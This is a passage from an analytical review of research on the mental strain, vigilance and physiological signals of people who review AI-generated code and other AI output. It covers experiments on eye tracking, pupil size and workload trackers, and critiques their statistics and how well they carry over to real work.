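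The experiment also tested whether a visible failure makes people more alert. Overall it didn't. People fixed about 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it. But they fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after the failure, compared with 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people more careful for a short time and that one success was enough to relax them again. They call the evidence suggestive because only six people had the sequence with a correct task in between. Another reason for doubt is that the rate fell to 9%. If the extra care had just worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, its level before any failure in that round. Either a success straight after a failure makes people less careful than they were at the start, or chance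 played a large part.

### Reading code with a chatbot

White and colleagues had 20 students read a short program, with or without a chatbot, and then answer four questions about it without the chatbot. Throughout, the students pressed a button in response to vibrations. Their responses were 12.7% slower while they read with the chatbot and 6.93% slower during the quiz that followed, or 11.2% slower overall, but their workload ratings didn't change.

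Participants scored almost the same on the quiz with the chatbot (3.22 out of 4) as without it (3.23). At least half of the scores in each condition were perfect, so the quiz could hardly have detected an improvement.

White and colleagues argue that the chatbot added work that students didn't notice. Besides understanding the code, students had to write questions, read the replies and compare them with what they saw on the screen. On this view, the chatbot also left them with a weaker understanding of the program, which made the quiz harder.

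A simpler explanation is that *any* second task would have slowed the students down. A student who read a manual on a second monitor, or answered messages from a friend, would also have had less attention for the vibrations. In that case, the result would be weak evidence about the effect of AI in particular.

Some of the evidence favours this simpler account. The slowdown was about the same for the shortest programs (8.9%) and the longest (9.5%), and it didn't depend on experience with Java. If the extra effort came from checking the chatbot's explanation against the code, it should grow with the amount of code. The slowdown was larger for medium-length programs (15.2%), but mainly because students responded unusually fast to those when working alone.

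Typing doesn't explain the result, because White and colleagues removed the periods when students were typing. Including them would have raised the overall slowdown to 13.5%. Students also missed more vibrations with the chatbot, responding to 93% of them instead of 97%, so the average response time may slightly understate the difference.

The slower responses in the quiz are the best argument against the simpler account, since the chatbot was gone by then, but a second task could also have delayed effects. Students who spent part of their reading time on the chatbot had less time for the code. The code was still on the screen during the quiz, so they may have been slower because they were still reading it. Some said they had read the chatbot's explanations almost entirely in place of the code. Messages from a friend could have had the same effect if they took up the same amount of time.

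Time pressure may also have contributed. Students had at most four to six minutes to read each program, depending on its length, with or without the chatbot, so reading the chatbot's replies could have increased the time pressure. For example, a student who needs five of the six minutes to read a long program uses 83% of the time allowed. If the replies take another minute and a half to read, she needs 108%.

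An experiment could separate these explanations by adding two conditions. In one, students would see the same explanation as fixed text beside the code, which would remove the conversation but keep the extra reading. In the other, they would exchange messages about something unrelated for the same length of time. If students were slower with the chatbot than in either of these conditions, the slowdown would come from something specific to working with it.

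The unchanged workload ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem. Students filled in the NASA-TLX after the quiz, so they may mostly have rated the quiz phase, where the difference was smaller. A short rating at the end of the reading phase would better test whether people misjudge their own effort.

### Code with an AI label

White and colleagues' students read human-written programs and had to check the chatbot's explanation. Professional reviewers more often judge code that they believe an AI system wrote. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether that belief changes how people review.

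In one experiment, 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all of the code, but some passages were labelled as AI-generated. Half of the participants saw a given passage with the label and half saw it without, so differences in the code itself couldn't explain the results.

Practitioners looked at labelled code for longer. The label added about five seconds of fixation time to a six-line passage that normally took 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to a more complex 25-line passage. It made little difference to very short or simple passages. Saccade length didn't change, with estimates ranging from roughly 7% shorter to 11% longer.

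Khojah and colleagues treat shorter saccades as a sign of closer reading, and conclude that people spent more time on labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly. The evidence that people spent more time is much stronger than the evidence that they were no more thorough. Saccade length depends heavily on how the text is laid out, and the text was the same. A reviewer who reads a function twice makes saccades of the same length both times, but may find the bug only on the second reading. The researchers had planted faults in the files but didn't score how many of them people found, which could have settled the question.

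The label also complicates the result because it included the request that had supposedly produced the code. Of the 32 practitioners, 14 said they used the request, and some went back and forth between it and the code to see whether they matched. People might spend just as much extra time on a human colleague's code if it came with a note explaining what it was meant to do. A comparison with human-written code that had such a note would show how much of the effect comes from the belief that AI wrote the code.

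Twenty practitioners said the label hadn't changed their approach or criteria. This doesn't necessarily contradict the gaze data, because someone can apply the same standards and take longer to be satisfied. But if a manager had asked whether they reviewed AI-written code differently, most of their answers would have missed a large difference in time.

Research suggests that believing a machine wrote the code can affect where people look as well as how long they look. Khojah and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers shifted some of their attention from the code to the tests when they thought a machine had written a patch. They also cite 2024 work by Tang and colleagues in which developers who knew that a language model had written the code searched more and looked back and forth more between code and comments.

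### Writing code with an assistant

*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) studied people who produced code with AI help, which combines writing with reviewing. Sixty students in Bari and Copenhagen spent up to 20 minutes on each of two Java tasks, one with ChatGPT and one without. Half used ChatGPT for the first task and half for the second. According to Burelli and colleagues, Tang's experiment also found that developers who knew where the code came from performed better but had a higher workload.

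The researchers' main measure of brain activity was the ratio of theta to alpha waves. Theta activity tends to rise and alpha activity to fall as mental demand increases, so a lower ratio suggests less mental engagement. In the first task, the ratio was lower among students who had ChatGPT (a difference of 1.16, p = 0.04 after correction for multiple tests). In the second task, the ratio did not differ significantly, but students with ChatGPT blinked about 1.8 more times per minute. Because visual load tends to suppress blinking, the researchers interpreted both the lower ratio and the more frequent blinking as signs that ChatGPT reduced mental engagement.

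It is odd for an effect to show up in brain waves in the first task and in blinks in the second. Differences between people offer a possible explanation, because an analysis of one task alone compares students who had ChatGPT with *other* students who didn't. Let $x$ be the true effect of ChatGPT on blinks per minute, and let $d$ be the number of extra blinks per minute that the students who used it second make in general. In the first task the other group had ChatGPT, and that group blinked 0.09 times more. In the second task the groups swapped, and the difference was 1.76:

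$$x - d = 0.09 \qquad\qquad x + d = 1.76$$

Adding the equations gives $x \approx 0.93$, and subtracting them gives $d \approx 0.84$. ChatGPT could therefore have added about one blink a minute in both tasks, while a chance difference between the groups hid this in the first task and doubled it in the second. The same calculation for brain waves gives a drop of about 0.5 in both tasks, less than half of the drop measured in the first task. The effects may instead have changed from one task to the next, and the figures fit both explanations equally well.

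The experiment's design allows a better comparison, between each student's own results, and averaging the two tasks approximates it. Both averaged results are still consistent with lower engagement, but the effects are smaller than the headline figures. The brain-wave ratio also depended on task order. Among students without ChatGPT, it was 1.03 lower in the second task than in the first, nearly as large a change as the one linked to ChatGPT in the first task. A system that used this ratio to measure effort could easily confuse the effect of an assistant's help with the effect of half an hour's work.

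The other signals showed no significant difference between working with and without ChatGPT. These were the number and length of fixations, two measures of heart rate variability and three of skin conductance. Only the 34 students in Bari wore the wristband that took the heart and skin measures, so the study could have missed small effects on these. The use of ChatGPT and the order of the tasks usually explained less than 10% of the variation in a signal, while differences between people explained much more.

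Burelli and colleagues also tested whether the signals predicted how correct a student's code was. In the middle of a task, more blinking was associated with better work when students coded alone and with worse work when they had ChatGPT. Each additional blink per minute multiplied the odds of an above-median score by 1.45 without ChatGPT and by 0.76 with it. With so many signals and three periods in each task, some such patterns will arise by chance. If this one is real, a program trained on people who write their own code would make wrong predictions about people who use an assistant.

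Students seemed to work harder with a chatbot in White and colleagues' experiment but less hard in Burelli's, perhaps because the tasks differed. White's students had to read a program with or without the chatbot, so using it was extra work. In Burelli's experiment, students had to write a program, and ChatGPT could do much of the writing for them. The effect of AI help on workload probably depends on how much work it removes and how much checking it adds. People who only review AI drafts have no writing left for AI to take over, so further AI help with the review may add to their workload, as the chatbot seemed to in White's experiment.

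### Letting gaze steer the assistant

Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis (2025), in *GazeCopilot*, used eye measures to help an AI assistant make code more readable. Their system tracked the eyes of 25 developers as they read badly written code and sent the assistant the signs of difficulty it detected, which the assistant used to rewrite the code. Developers understood the rewritten code better than when they wrote their own instructions or when the assistant received a fixed message listing all the signs of difficulty as present.

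This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the system had measured difficulty correctly. It looked for average fixations longer than 241 milliseconds and for more than 2.89 fixations a second, and treated both as signs of trouble. These two measures are nearly opposites. At 2.89 fixations a second, with 30 milliseconds for each saccade, the average fixation lasts about 316 milliseconds. If the tracker recorded a developer's eyes without gaps, the result would be:

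- With average fixations below 241 milliseconds, she would exceed the limit for fixations per second.
- Between 241 and 316 milliseconds, she would exceed both limits.
- Above 316 milliseconds, she would exceed the limit for fixation length.

She would therefore show at least one sign of difficulty even if she read easily. The system also took its baseline pupil size from the first 60 milliseconds of the session, which is shorter than a blink, so a single disturbance could distort every later pupil measurement.

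The system's messages may have worked better than the fixed one because they were shorter and led the assistant to change less. Elfares and colleagues could test this by sometimes giving the assistant another developer's gaze data. If the rewritten code were just as easy to understand, the benefit wouldn't have come from tracking the reader's own gaze.

### The experiments side by side

The table leaves out the gaze-steering experiment, which tested a tool for rewriting code and didn't ask people to approve or reject it.

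| Experiment | People | Work | Time limit | Planted errors | What changed | What didn't clearly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36, mostly intermediate programmers | Checking an agent's code | None mentioned | Yes, and scored | Time, typing pauses and rated thoroughness (fixed against unfixed defects) | Confidence, gaze, heart, breathing |
| White and colleagues | 20 students | Reading code, with and without a chatbot | 4–6 minutes to read, 2–3 for the quiz | No | Responses to the side task | NASA-TLX, quiz scores |
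| Khojah and colleagues | 32 practitioners | Reviewing code, with and without an AI label | 10 minutes per file | Yes, but not scored | Total fixation time | Saccade length |
| Burelli and colleagues | 60 students | Writing code, with and without ChatGPT | 20 minutes per task | No | Brain waves in the first task, blinks in the second | Fixations, heart, skin |

None of these four experiments manipulated time pressure. Three had time limits, which may have made everyone hurry, but the limits were the same in every condition, so the results can't show what would have happened with more time. Dissanayake and colleagues' evidence on time pressure comes from interviews, in which people said they checked less when rushed.

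Swaroop and colleagues, using puzzles, and Rosbach and colleagues, studying pathologists, did manipulate time pressure, but they judged reliance on AI advice only from people's answers. Liu and colleagues recorded bodily signals under a timer, but their participants had no AI output to check. Claiming from these combined results that a reviewer's pupils will widen as she starts to miss errors would be guesswork.

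All four experiments in the table also concern programming, where checking differs from other kinds of review in ways that affect the measures. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, so a log can record much of her checking. A radiologist comparing an AI system's report with a scan, or a moderator deciding whether a post breaks the rules, does most of the checking by looking and thinking. They may hardly type, so their typing pauses would reveal little. Their gaze might reveal more, because the error is often in one particular place. The pathologists' results suggest that reliance under time pressure isn't limited to puzzles or code, but they don't show which signals would reveal it.

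A direct test would have people review AI output with planted errors, with and without a deadline, while researchers record their eyes and their responses to a side task. Suppose people catch 40% of silent defects without a deadline and 30% with one. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 355 reviews of faulty items in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Dissanayake and colleagues had 71 altogether. Thirty-six people could supply enough if each reviewed ten faulty items with a deadline and ten without, though somewhat more people would be safer because reviews by the same person tend to be alike. Researchers would also have to spread the faulty items among many correct ones, since people who come to expect an error in every item no longer review as they would at work.

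## Do laboratory findings hold in real oversight work?

Ecological validity is the extent to which a study's findings hold in the everyday setting that researchers want to understand. A carefully controlled experiment can have little of it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people checked six pieces of code in one session, and four of the pieces were faulty at first. These conditions differ from those of the refund reviewer, who checks hundreds of claims every day, nearly all of them sound.

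### What changes outside the laboratory

| At work | Measures most at risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hours instead of minutes | Baseline pupil size, blink rate | Both drift as people tire, so a baseline from the morning may not suit the afternoon |
| Changing light | Pupil size | Sunlight on the desk can outweigh any effect of effort |
| Free movement | Heart rate, gaze | Climbing stairs raises the pulse, and turning away from the screen leaves gaps in the gaze data |
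| Mixed tasks | Fixations, saccades, typing pauses | Switching from a letter to a table changes them even if workload stays the same |
| Rare errors | Error detection, reaction times | There are few errors to count, and attention drifts during long uneventful stretches |
| Real stakes | Pupil size, skin conductance, self-report | Worry raises arousal, and people may hide strain from an employer |
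| Expert staff | Fixations, workload ratings | Experts look at fewer things for longer, and may find the same task easier |

The biggest obstacle to measuring how well reviewers catch errors in real work is that errors are rare. Suppose one refund claim in 200 contains an error. A reviewer who checks 360 claims a day would see an average of 1.8 errors a day. Comparing detection with and without a deadline could require 355 faulty claims in each condition, which is nearly 200 working days per condition for one reviewer, or ten days for a team of 20. Planting extra errors would speed this up, but could make reviewers more alert than usual.

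### Workload measures on the job

Researchers have used most of the usual instruments on people at work. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* (Diarra, Theurel and Paty, 2025) collected 35 studies that measured workers, or similar groups such as cadets, in real or nearly real conditions. The search ran to March 2023 and excluded driving, which other reviews had covered. Industry supplied 34% of the studies, aviation 17%, construction 14%, shipping 12%, medicine 11%, office work 9% and traffic control 3%. The review defined "nearly real" broadly enough to include flight simulators and masons working with a robot in virtual reality.

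The table shows how eye measurements changed as workload rose, for the studies where Diarra and colleagues report a direction of change. A dash means they give no result.

| Work | Pupils | Fixation duration | Number or rate of fixations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery (a review of earlier studies) | Larger | Longer | Lower |
| Factory work | Larger | – | Lower |
| Chemical plant | Larger | – | – |
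| Construction | – | Longer | Higher |
| Forklift driving | Smaller | Longer | Higher |

Laboratory findings on pupil size held fairly well in real work, although one surgical study found no significant effect. The forklift result may reflect changes in light more than workload, because drivers move around a warehouse. Surgeons blinked less often, as people do in most laboratory tasks with a lot to look at.

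Fixations are harder to interpret. They got longer as workload rose in all three jobs where the review gives a direction, but they usually got shorter in the examples in Tao and colleagues' 2019 review, which came mostly from simulated flight and driving. The number of fixations rose with workload in two jobs and fell in two. Diarra and colleagues still list both longer and more frequent fixations as signs of high workload, although the two can hardly occur together, because longer fixations leave time for fewer of them.

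About three of the 35 studies took place in offices, the setting most like that of someone reviewing AI output. For these, the review lists measures of brain activity, heart rate variability and cortisol, a hormone that rises with stress, but no eye measures. So the field evidence for eye measures comes from people whose work involves cutting, lifting, building or steering. Diarra and colleagues also didn't compare how well the measures distinguish levels of workload, which they leave to future research.

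A heart rate standard developed for one job can fit another badly. One study of 28 workers in the machine-processing industry proposed that 70 to 100 beats a minute indicates low workload and 100 to 125 moderate workload. Because these thresholds largely reflect physical work, a reviewer at a desk would hardly ever leave the "low" range, however hard the claim she was checking. Heart rate variability may be a more useful measure of her workload. It fell both in office workers under higher workload and in 16 operators at an urban traffic control centre when traffic got denser. Heart rate rose in the traffic operators but didn't change significantly in the office workers.

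### Taking over from an automated truck

The traffic operators supervised a flow of vehicles. A Newcastle University study, *Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2024), comes closer to supervising an AI agent. It used a 40-tonne electric truck that carried goods between two companies in north-east England. The truck was Level 4, meaning it drove itself within set limits. When it reached a limit, it stopped and alerted a remote driver, who either took control or decided whether it could proceed.

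In one condition the remote drivers watched the screens throughout, and in the other they read from a tablet until they were needed. The first two rows of the table give average times from the moment the driver received authorisation to act. The last row is calculated by subtraction.

| Seconds | Watching | Reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the first reaction | 2.9 | 8.2 | +5.3 |
| To the decision | 6.1 | 10.3 | +4.2 |
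| From first reaction to decision | 3.2 | 2.1 | −1.1 |

The delays of 5.3 and 4.2 seconds are counted from the same moment, so they can't be added together. Reading delayed the drivers by about four seconds in all. Once they had started to react, they reached a decision slightly faster than the drivers who had been watching, perhaps because they looked at the road while putting the tablet down. Some of the delay was the time it took to free their hands.

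The result probably applies to a developer who answers messages while a coding agent works. She would take a few seconds longer to respond when the agent asks for permission, which matters little if the agent has stopped safely. The truck study timed decisions without scoring them, so it doesn't show whether she would then decide well.

The study also recorded gaze and displayed it as heat maps, which colour the areas where people looked longest. Fixations were longest when drivers steered the truck themselves. The researchers take this as a sign of higher workload, but it could equally be because steering requires drivers to keep looking at the road. They also infer a slightly higher workload in the reading condition because drivers divided their gaze between the tablet and the monitors, but drivers told to read from a tablet would look at it whatever their workload. Few fully trained remote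 drivers were available, so the habits of one or two people could also have affected the averages.

### Why watching for rare errors is tiring

The truck alerted its driver when it needed help, but nothing alerts a reviewer to a silent defect in a refund claim. Finding one takes vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events over a long period. People usually miss more of these events the longer they keep watch.

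A reviewer's suspicions are also unreliable when errors are rare. Suppose she catches 80% of the errors and wrongly suspects 2% of sound claims. Each day she rightly suspects about 1.4 claims and wrongly suspects about seven, so five out of six suspicions are wrong. She may reasonably conclude that following them up is a waste of time.

In *How Effortful Is Boredom?*, Radtke, Wolff and Martarelli (2025) explain why such uneventful work is tiring. They treat boredom as a signal that people could be using their time better. Carrying on despite that signal takes self-control, which takes effort, so a task that is easy enough to be boring can still be effortful.

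One study tested 95 people, most of them young, on two versions of the Stroop task. In the easy version, the colour of each word always matched its meaning. In the hard version it never did, and people sometimes had to report the word instead of the colour. Each person did both versions on different days and gave ratings from 1 to 9 at eleven points during each. People rated the easy version 3.0 for difficulty and 5.5 for boredom, and the hard version 6.7 and 4.0. They made errors on 4% of easy trials and 19% of hard ones. Yet they reported slightly more fatigue in the easy version, and said it took more and more effort as it went on.

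In both versions, people's baseline pupil size and their pupils' brief responses to each word shrank over the session. But in the easy version, baseline pupil size was larger when people said that boredom was forcing them to make more effort. By a rough calculation from Radtke and colleagues' estimates, this effect offset only about a quarter of the shrinkage. A bored reviewer's pupils could therefore shrink steadily while she finds it increasingly hard to keep going.

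The link between boredom and baseline pupil size needs confirmation because it comes from an exploratory analysis. In the comparison Radtke and colleagues had planned, their statistical criteria gave conflicting results on whether boredom-related effort helped predict pupil size. The effect on later work is also uncertain. People who reported more boredom-related effort responded more slowly, by about 10 milliseconds per rating point, in a different task immediately afterwards, but people who get bored easily might be slower at that task anyway.

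Evidence on longer sessions is inconsistent. Radtke and colleagues describe one earlier study in which brief pupil responses gradually shrank, another in which they grew, and a third in which average pupil size fell and then tended to rise. The tasks differed in length, which might explain the different results if people try harder for a while as boredom sets in and later stop trying. Radtke and colleagues call their comparison of these studies highly speculative. Their own sessions lasted only 40 to 50 minutes, in a dark room with the participant's head on a chin rest, so the results are not a sound basis for predicting how a reviewer's pupils will behave after six hours of work in daylight.

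### What a small pupil can mean

Small pupils at four o'clock could mean that the refund reviewer's work is easy, or that she is bored or exhausted. A single reading can't distinguish these explanations, but her response to a hard and unusual claim might. ISO's distinction between fatigue and monotony suggests the following predictions.

| State | Pupils when the unusual claim arrives | What should restore her |
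|---|---|---|
| Finding the work easy | Widen as usual | She needs nothing |
| Bored | Widen as usual, perhaps after a slow start | Different work |
| Exhausted | Widen only a little | Rest |

This test wouldn't distinguish ease from boredom very well, so asking her how bored she is would help. She could also do a brief side task beforehand, since drifting attention should make some of her responses very slow. If her pupils barely widened at the unusual claim, the researcher would still have to check that she had read it.

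### Oversight on a submarine

Some workplaces can't run such tests because they can't use the sensors. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) considers a sailor who helps to run a submarine's combat systems and, under the paper's proposed concept, also monitors the security of nearly a thousand networked devices. An AI system investigates anomalies and gives reasons for its classifications, which the sailor should review. Signs of a real intrusion appear in the same list as warnings about old printer software. Some warnings never clear, and after enough of these the sailor stops believing the display.

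This is alert fatigue, and it also occurs outside submarines. Conklin and colleagues cite a report by Vectra AI in which computer-security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, couldn't deal with 67% of them and considered 83% false. Vectra AI sells security software, so these figures may be too high. But false alarms are also common in hospitals, where studies have found that 85% to 99% of alarms are invalid.

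Conklin and colleagues note that laboratory systems estimate workload with more than 90% accuracy, but need body-worn sensors and eye trackers that would be unacceptable on a submarine watch. They propose estimating workload from data the submarine already records. More than 15 nearby vessels, or three manoeuvres within an hour, would count as high load, and running deep would count as low. When load is high, the AI system would handle more of the minor alerts.

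In ISO's terms, these data describe the stress on the crew rather than the strain in any one person, so a rested sailor and an exhausted one would get the same score. The rules also count a quiet watch as spare capacity. If Radtke and colleagues are right about boredom, a sailor who has seen nothing for three hours may be less fit to review a long chain of reasoning than one who is moderately busy. Conklin and colleagues plan to require occasional reviews, which might help. They describe the link between the submarine's data and the quality of human review as an untested hypothesis.

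### The "brain fry" survey

Few physiological studies have examined people who review AI output at work, so most of what is known about their strain comes from surveys. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues in *Harvard Business Review*, reports a survey of 1,488 US workers. According to Search Engine Journal, all of them worked full-time at large companies and answered in January 2026.

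The main result depends heavily on the wording of one question. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of AI users said yes when asked whether using or overseeing AI tools too much had ever mentally tired them beyond their capacity. To say yes, people had to accept that AI was the cause. Someone who had slept badly and spent the day checking AI drafts would have had to guess which of the two had tired them. The question also covered any past experience, so one bad afternoon counted as much as daily exhaustion.

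Close oversight of AI went with 12% more mental fatigue, 14% more mental effort and 19% more information overload, according to Particle.news' *Harvard Study Finds 'AI Brain Fry' Affecting 14% of Heavy AI Users*. This was a cross-sectional survey, meaning that it asked people once, at a single time. Busy people may both oversee more AI and be more tired. Suppose that half of 1,000 workers have busy jobs and average 3.5 on a five-point fatigue scale, while the rest average 2.5. If 65% of the busy workers and 30% of the others oversee AI closely, the averages are:

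- 3.18 for those who oversee AI closely
- 2.83 for those who don't

The gap is 12% even though overseeing AI has no effect on anyone in this example. Adjusting for how busy people are could remove the gap, but only if the survey measured busyness well. Surveying the same people again after their oversight duties changed would be a better test.

The findings on mistakes have a similar weakness. UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business* reports 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones among people with brain fry. People reported these errors themselves, so the figures leave out any defect that a reviewer missed and never heard about. Tired people may make more errors, but people who have just made a serious error may also feel more tired or be quicker to blame the tools.

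BCG, a consultancy that advises companies on using AI, carried out the study with at least one researcher from the University of California, Riverside. It has a commercial interest in a problem that better management can solve, but also in companies continuing to adopt AI, which could lead it to play the problem down. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but they are reasons to want an independent replication. In its publicity, BCG also implies cause and effect, which the study's design can't establish. It suggests in its summary of the article that AI tools "may be causing the mental exhaustion", and elsewhere on its site it cites Bedard and colleagues' findings as evidence that brain fry can increase errors and the intention to quit.

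Researchers can still use the survey to decide where to look. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* reports that 26% of marketing staff reported brain fry, compared with 18% in software development and about 9% in management. Workers who used AI to take over repetitive tasks reported less stress, according to CBS News' *Is AI productivity prompting burnout?*. One consultant told CBS News that he keeps several windows open because one task takes AI five seconds, another 50 seconds and another five minutes. If his experience is typical, researchers should measure waiting and task switching as well as checking time.

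### What developers say about reviewing AI-written code

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written code changes. Since such changes became common in their projects, 78% reported having more changes to review, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant.

Many respondents said that a person can use AI to produce a large change in minutes, leaving the reviewer to work out what it is for, whether it handles unusual cases and who will maintain it. In answers to an open question about this imbalance, 55 people described strain or frustration at having such work passed on to them. That is 43% of the 128 answers that the researchers could classify, but only 23% of everyone surveyed. The researchers also invited such answers by asking people to compare reviewing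 code that took someone a lot of effort with reviewing code that came from a prompt.

Respondents were less willing to approve AI-written code than human-written code without further explanation, even when it had passed its automatic tests. For changes meant to tidy code without altering what it does, 52% were likely to approve human-written code, compared with 20% for AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues regard such gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship, because the question about AI always came second and its wording differed slightly.

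These university researchers don't share BCG's commercial interest, but people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer their survey. The researchers found 3,873 email addresses, also advertised on LinkedIn, and received 261 responses. If they wrote to every address, at most about 7% of those people replied. They wrote their own questions instead of using an established scale such as the NASA-TLX, so nobody can compare the strain people described with laboratory scores.

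Records of actual reviews partly support the survey. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. The extra rounds suggest that reviewers did more work, but not necessarily that they felt more strain.

### Do the measures mean the same thing at work?

The best argument for using laboratory measures in the workplace is that the body works the same way in both settings. Pupils generally widened with workload among surgeons and factory workers, as they do among students doing mental arithmetic. Heart rate variability fell in an office and a traffic control centre, as it does in many experiments. If the lighting is steady, the documents are similar and each reviewer is compared only with herself, there is no obvious reason why her pupils should stop responding to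 effort at her own desk.

Even if an effect found in the laboratory also occurs at work, it may be much harder to detect there. Suppose that hard claims widen a reviewer's pupils by 0.10 mm more than easy ones in both settings, but random variation between claims has a standard deviation of 0.20 mm in the laboratory and 0.60 mm at work. She would need to review nine times as many claims at work for an equally precise comparison. If 100 claims were enough in the laboratory, she would need 900 at work, which would take 20 hours at 45 claims an hour.

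Critics can point to more direct evidence that the measures behave differently at work. Diarra and colleagues cite older research in which heart rate varied by up to 50% in the field but no more than 10% in the laboratory, and laboratory and field measurements correlated only weakly. A measure can still be useful despite a weak correlation. If a heavy workload raises Anna's pulse by 4 beats a minute in the laboratory and 12 at work, and Beth's by 8 and 9, then Beth has the larger increase in the laboratory and Anna has the larger one at work, but each woman's pulse rises with her workload in both settings. An employer would be wrong to select reviewers by their laboratory readings, but could still learn something by comparing each woman's own readings under different workloads.

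Stress is a more serious problem because it affects many of the same signals and is harder to keep out of a workplace. Diarra and colleagues recommend measuring it separately, for example with an anxiety questionnaire. Otherwise, if a reviewer's pupils widen because her manager announced redundancies that day, the claims she reviewed might seem unusually difficult.

Reviewers at work can also avoid hard tasks in ways that most experiments don't allow. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 51% said they were more likely to postpone or skip a very large AI-written change that hadn't been split into parts, and 65% said the same of one with a vague description. An experiment might correctly show that large changes take more effort to review, but at work a reviewer's pupils might not widen for the same change because she sent it back after ten seconds. Pupil size would then be a poor measure of how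 demanding her queue was, even though it still measured her effort well.

Researchers could test how far the measures carry over by recording the same reviewers in a controlled session and on several ordinary shifts, with similar claims, steady lighting and a log of everything they send back or postpone. If a reviewer's pupils widen more for hard claims than for easy ones in both settings, the measure has carried over, even if the difference is less clear at work. If the difference disappears at work, researchers could use the log to check whether she was still reading the hard claims. If she was, and there were enough claims to detect the effect, her pupils were probably responding mainly to something other than the claims' difficulty on those shifts.

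## Can a reviewer's strain be tracked as the work goes on?

A live tracker has to estimate a reviewer's strain from the last few seconds or minutes of recordings, early enough for her to take a break or for someone to slow the queue. Confirming that her pupils respond to hard claims at her own desk, by contrast, could take many hours of recordings. Several laboratories have built live trackers, mostly for people who supervise vehicles or robots.

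### How a tracker works

For the refund reviewer, a typical tracker would work like this:

1. A camera below her screen records her pupils and gaze, and a wristband records her skin conductance.
2. Software removes blinks and other errors, cuts the recordings into windows of perhaps 30 seconds, and calculates features such as average pupil size for each window.
3. It compares these features with her personal baseline, because a 4 mm pupil may be large for her and small for a colleague.
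4. A model turns the features into a probability that she is strained. The model has learned from earlier windows that somebody labelled "strained" or "not strained".
5. If the probability exceeds a threshold, such as 70%, the system raises an alarm.

Short measurement windows allow a quick reaction but make it hard to tell a moment of concentration from lasting strain. Luo, Weng and colleagues used four-second windows in *Real-time Workload Estimation Using Eye Tracking*. Other trackers use windows of ten or thirty seconds.

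The choice of baseline involves a similar compromise. Updating it every half hour works well for tracking brief peaks in load, because the software can then adjust for changes in daylight. But updating would also hide the reviewer's growing tiredness, so a fixed baseline is better for tracking slow decline, provided the lighting is steady.

### What the label means

The label is the weakest part of most trackers, because nobody can look up how strained a person was in a given time window. Researchers instead train the model to predict a substitute. Of the 25 experiments that Alsanousi and Prabhu reviewed, 21 varied the demands of the task, 18 asked people for ratings and 16 measured performance, and many combined these methods.

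The choice matters most for a reviewer who has started approving hard claims unread:

| Label used in training | What the model tries to predict | Correct label for this reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | Whether the claim is a hard one | High, although she is making little effort |
| Self-report | How she would rate her workload | Low, if she feels relaxed |
| Errors | Whether she is likely to miss something | High, if someone knows what she missed |

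Liu and colleagues' programs for sorting timed web questions also gave different results depending on whether the labels came from people's ratings or from the task design. Meteier et al. (2022), in *Relevant physiological indicators for assessing workload*, trained models on both kinds of label in a study of automated driving. Skin conductance and breathing were the best inputs for predicting the level of load set by the task, while the best model of people's ratings also used heart recordings. Accuracy was higher for people who did better on the task, possibly because some of the others had stopped trying. For those people, a label of "high load" would have described the task but not how hard they were working.

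*Predicting Operator Workload from Oculometric Data in High-Demand Environments* (Pogliano, Colavincenzo and colleagues, 2025) used eye data to predict people's own ratings of their workload. The 28 participants did five rounds of a multitasking test and rated their workload after each. The researchers grouped the ratings into low, moderate and high, and added rest as a fourth category. On people whose data was not used to train it, the best model had an average F1 score of 0.77. (F1 combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its verdicts that are right, and 1 is perfect.) But the model recognised only 56% of the high-workload rounds, which are the most important ones to catch, and the test included only five or six people.

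A rating for a whole round also doesn't show which minute was hard. Pogliano and colleagues tried the model live on five people and asked them afterwards which parts had been demanding. The answers generally matched the model's output, but all five had already taken part in the main study, so the model may have been trained on their data.

Performance labels come closest to what an employer wants to know. *Signals of Success and Struggle* (2026) describes a model that used people's bodily signals during an easy session to predict whether they would win or lose a later, harder one. Because the model made only one prediction per person, this approach might show which reviewers need help, but not when a particular reviewer starts to miss errors. Predicting that would require labels for individual claims. If a reviewer gets ten planted errors a day and misses two a day, collecting 100 examples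 of failure takes 50 working days.

### A tracker for remote assistants

A German Aerospace Center study, *Multimodal Assessment of Mental Workload During Automated Vehicle Remote Assistance* (2025), tested a workload tracker on work that resembles supervising an AI agent. Thirty-seven people with engineering or technical qualifications used a seven-screen workstation to help simulated automated vehicles that couldn't continue alone, for example by clearing a vehicle to proceed or choosing another route.

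In some runs, participants also heard a digit every five seconds and said aloud whether it matched the previous digit (medium workload) or the digit two steps back (high workload). Runs without digits counted as low workload. Participants reported a higher workload with the digits and did worse at helping the vehicles.

Only two of the eight measures differed significantly between conditions. Pupil size distinguished the harder version from the easier one and from no digits. Skin conductance distinguished both versions from no digits, but not from each other. A model using these two signals correctly identified the condition 58% of the time in people it had no data on, compared with 33% for random guessing.

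| Condition | Share the model recognised | Share of its verdicts that were right |
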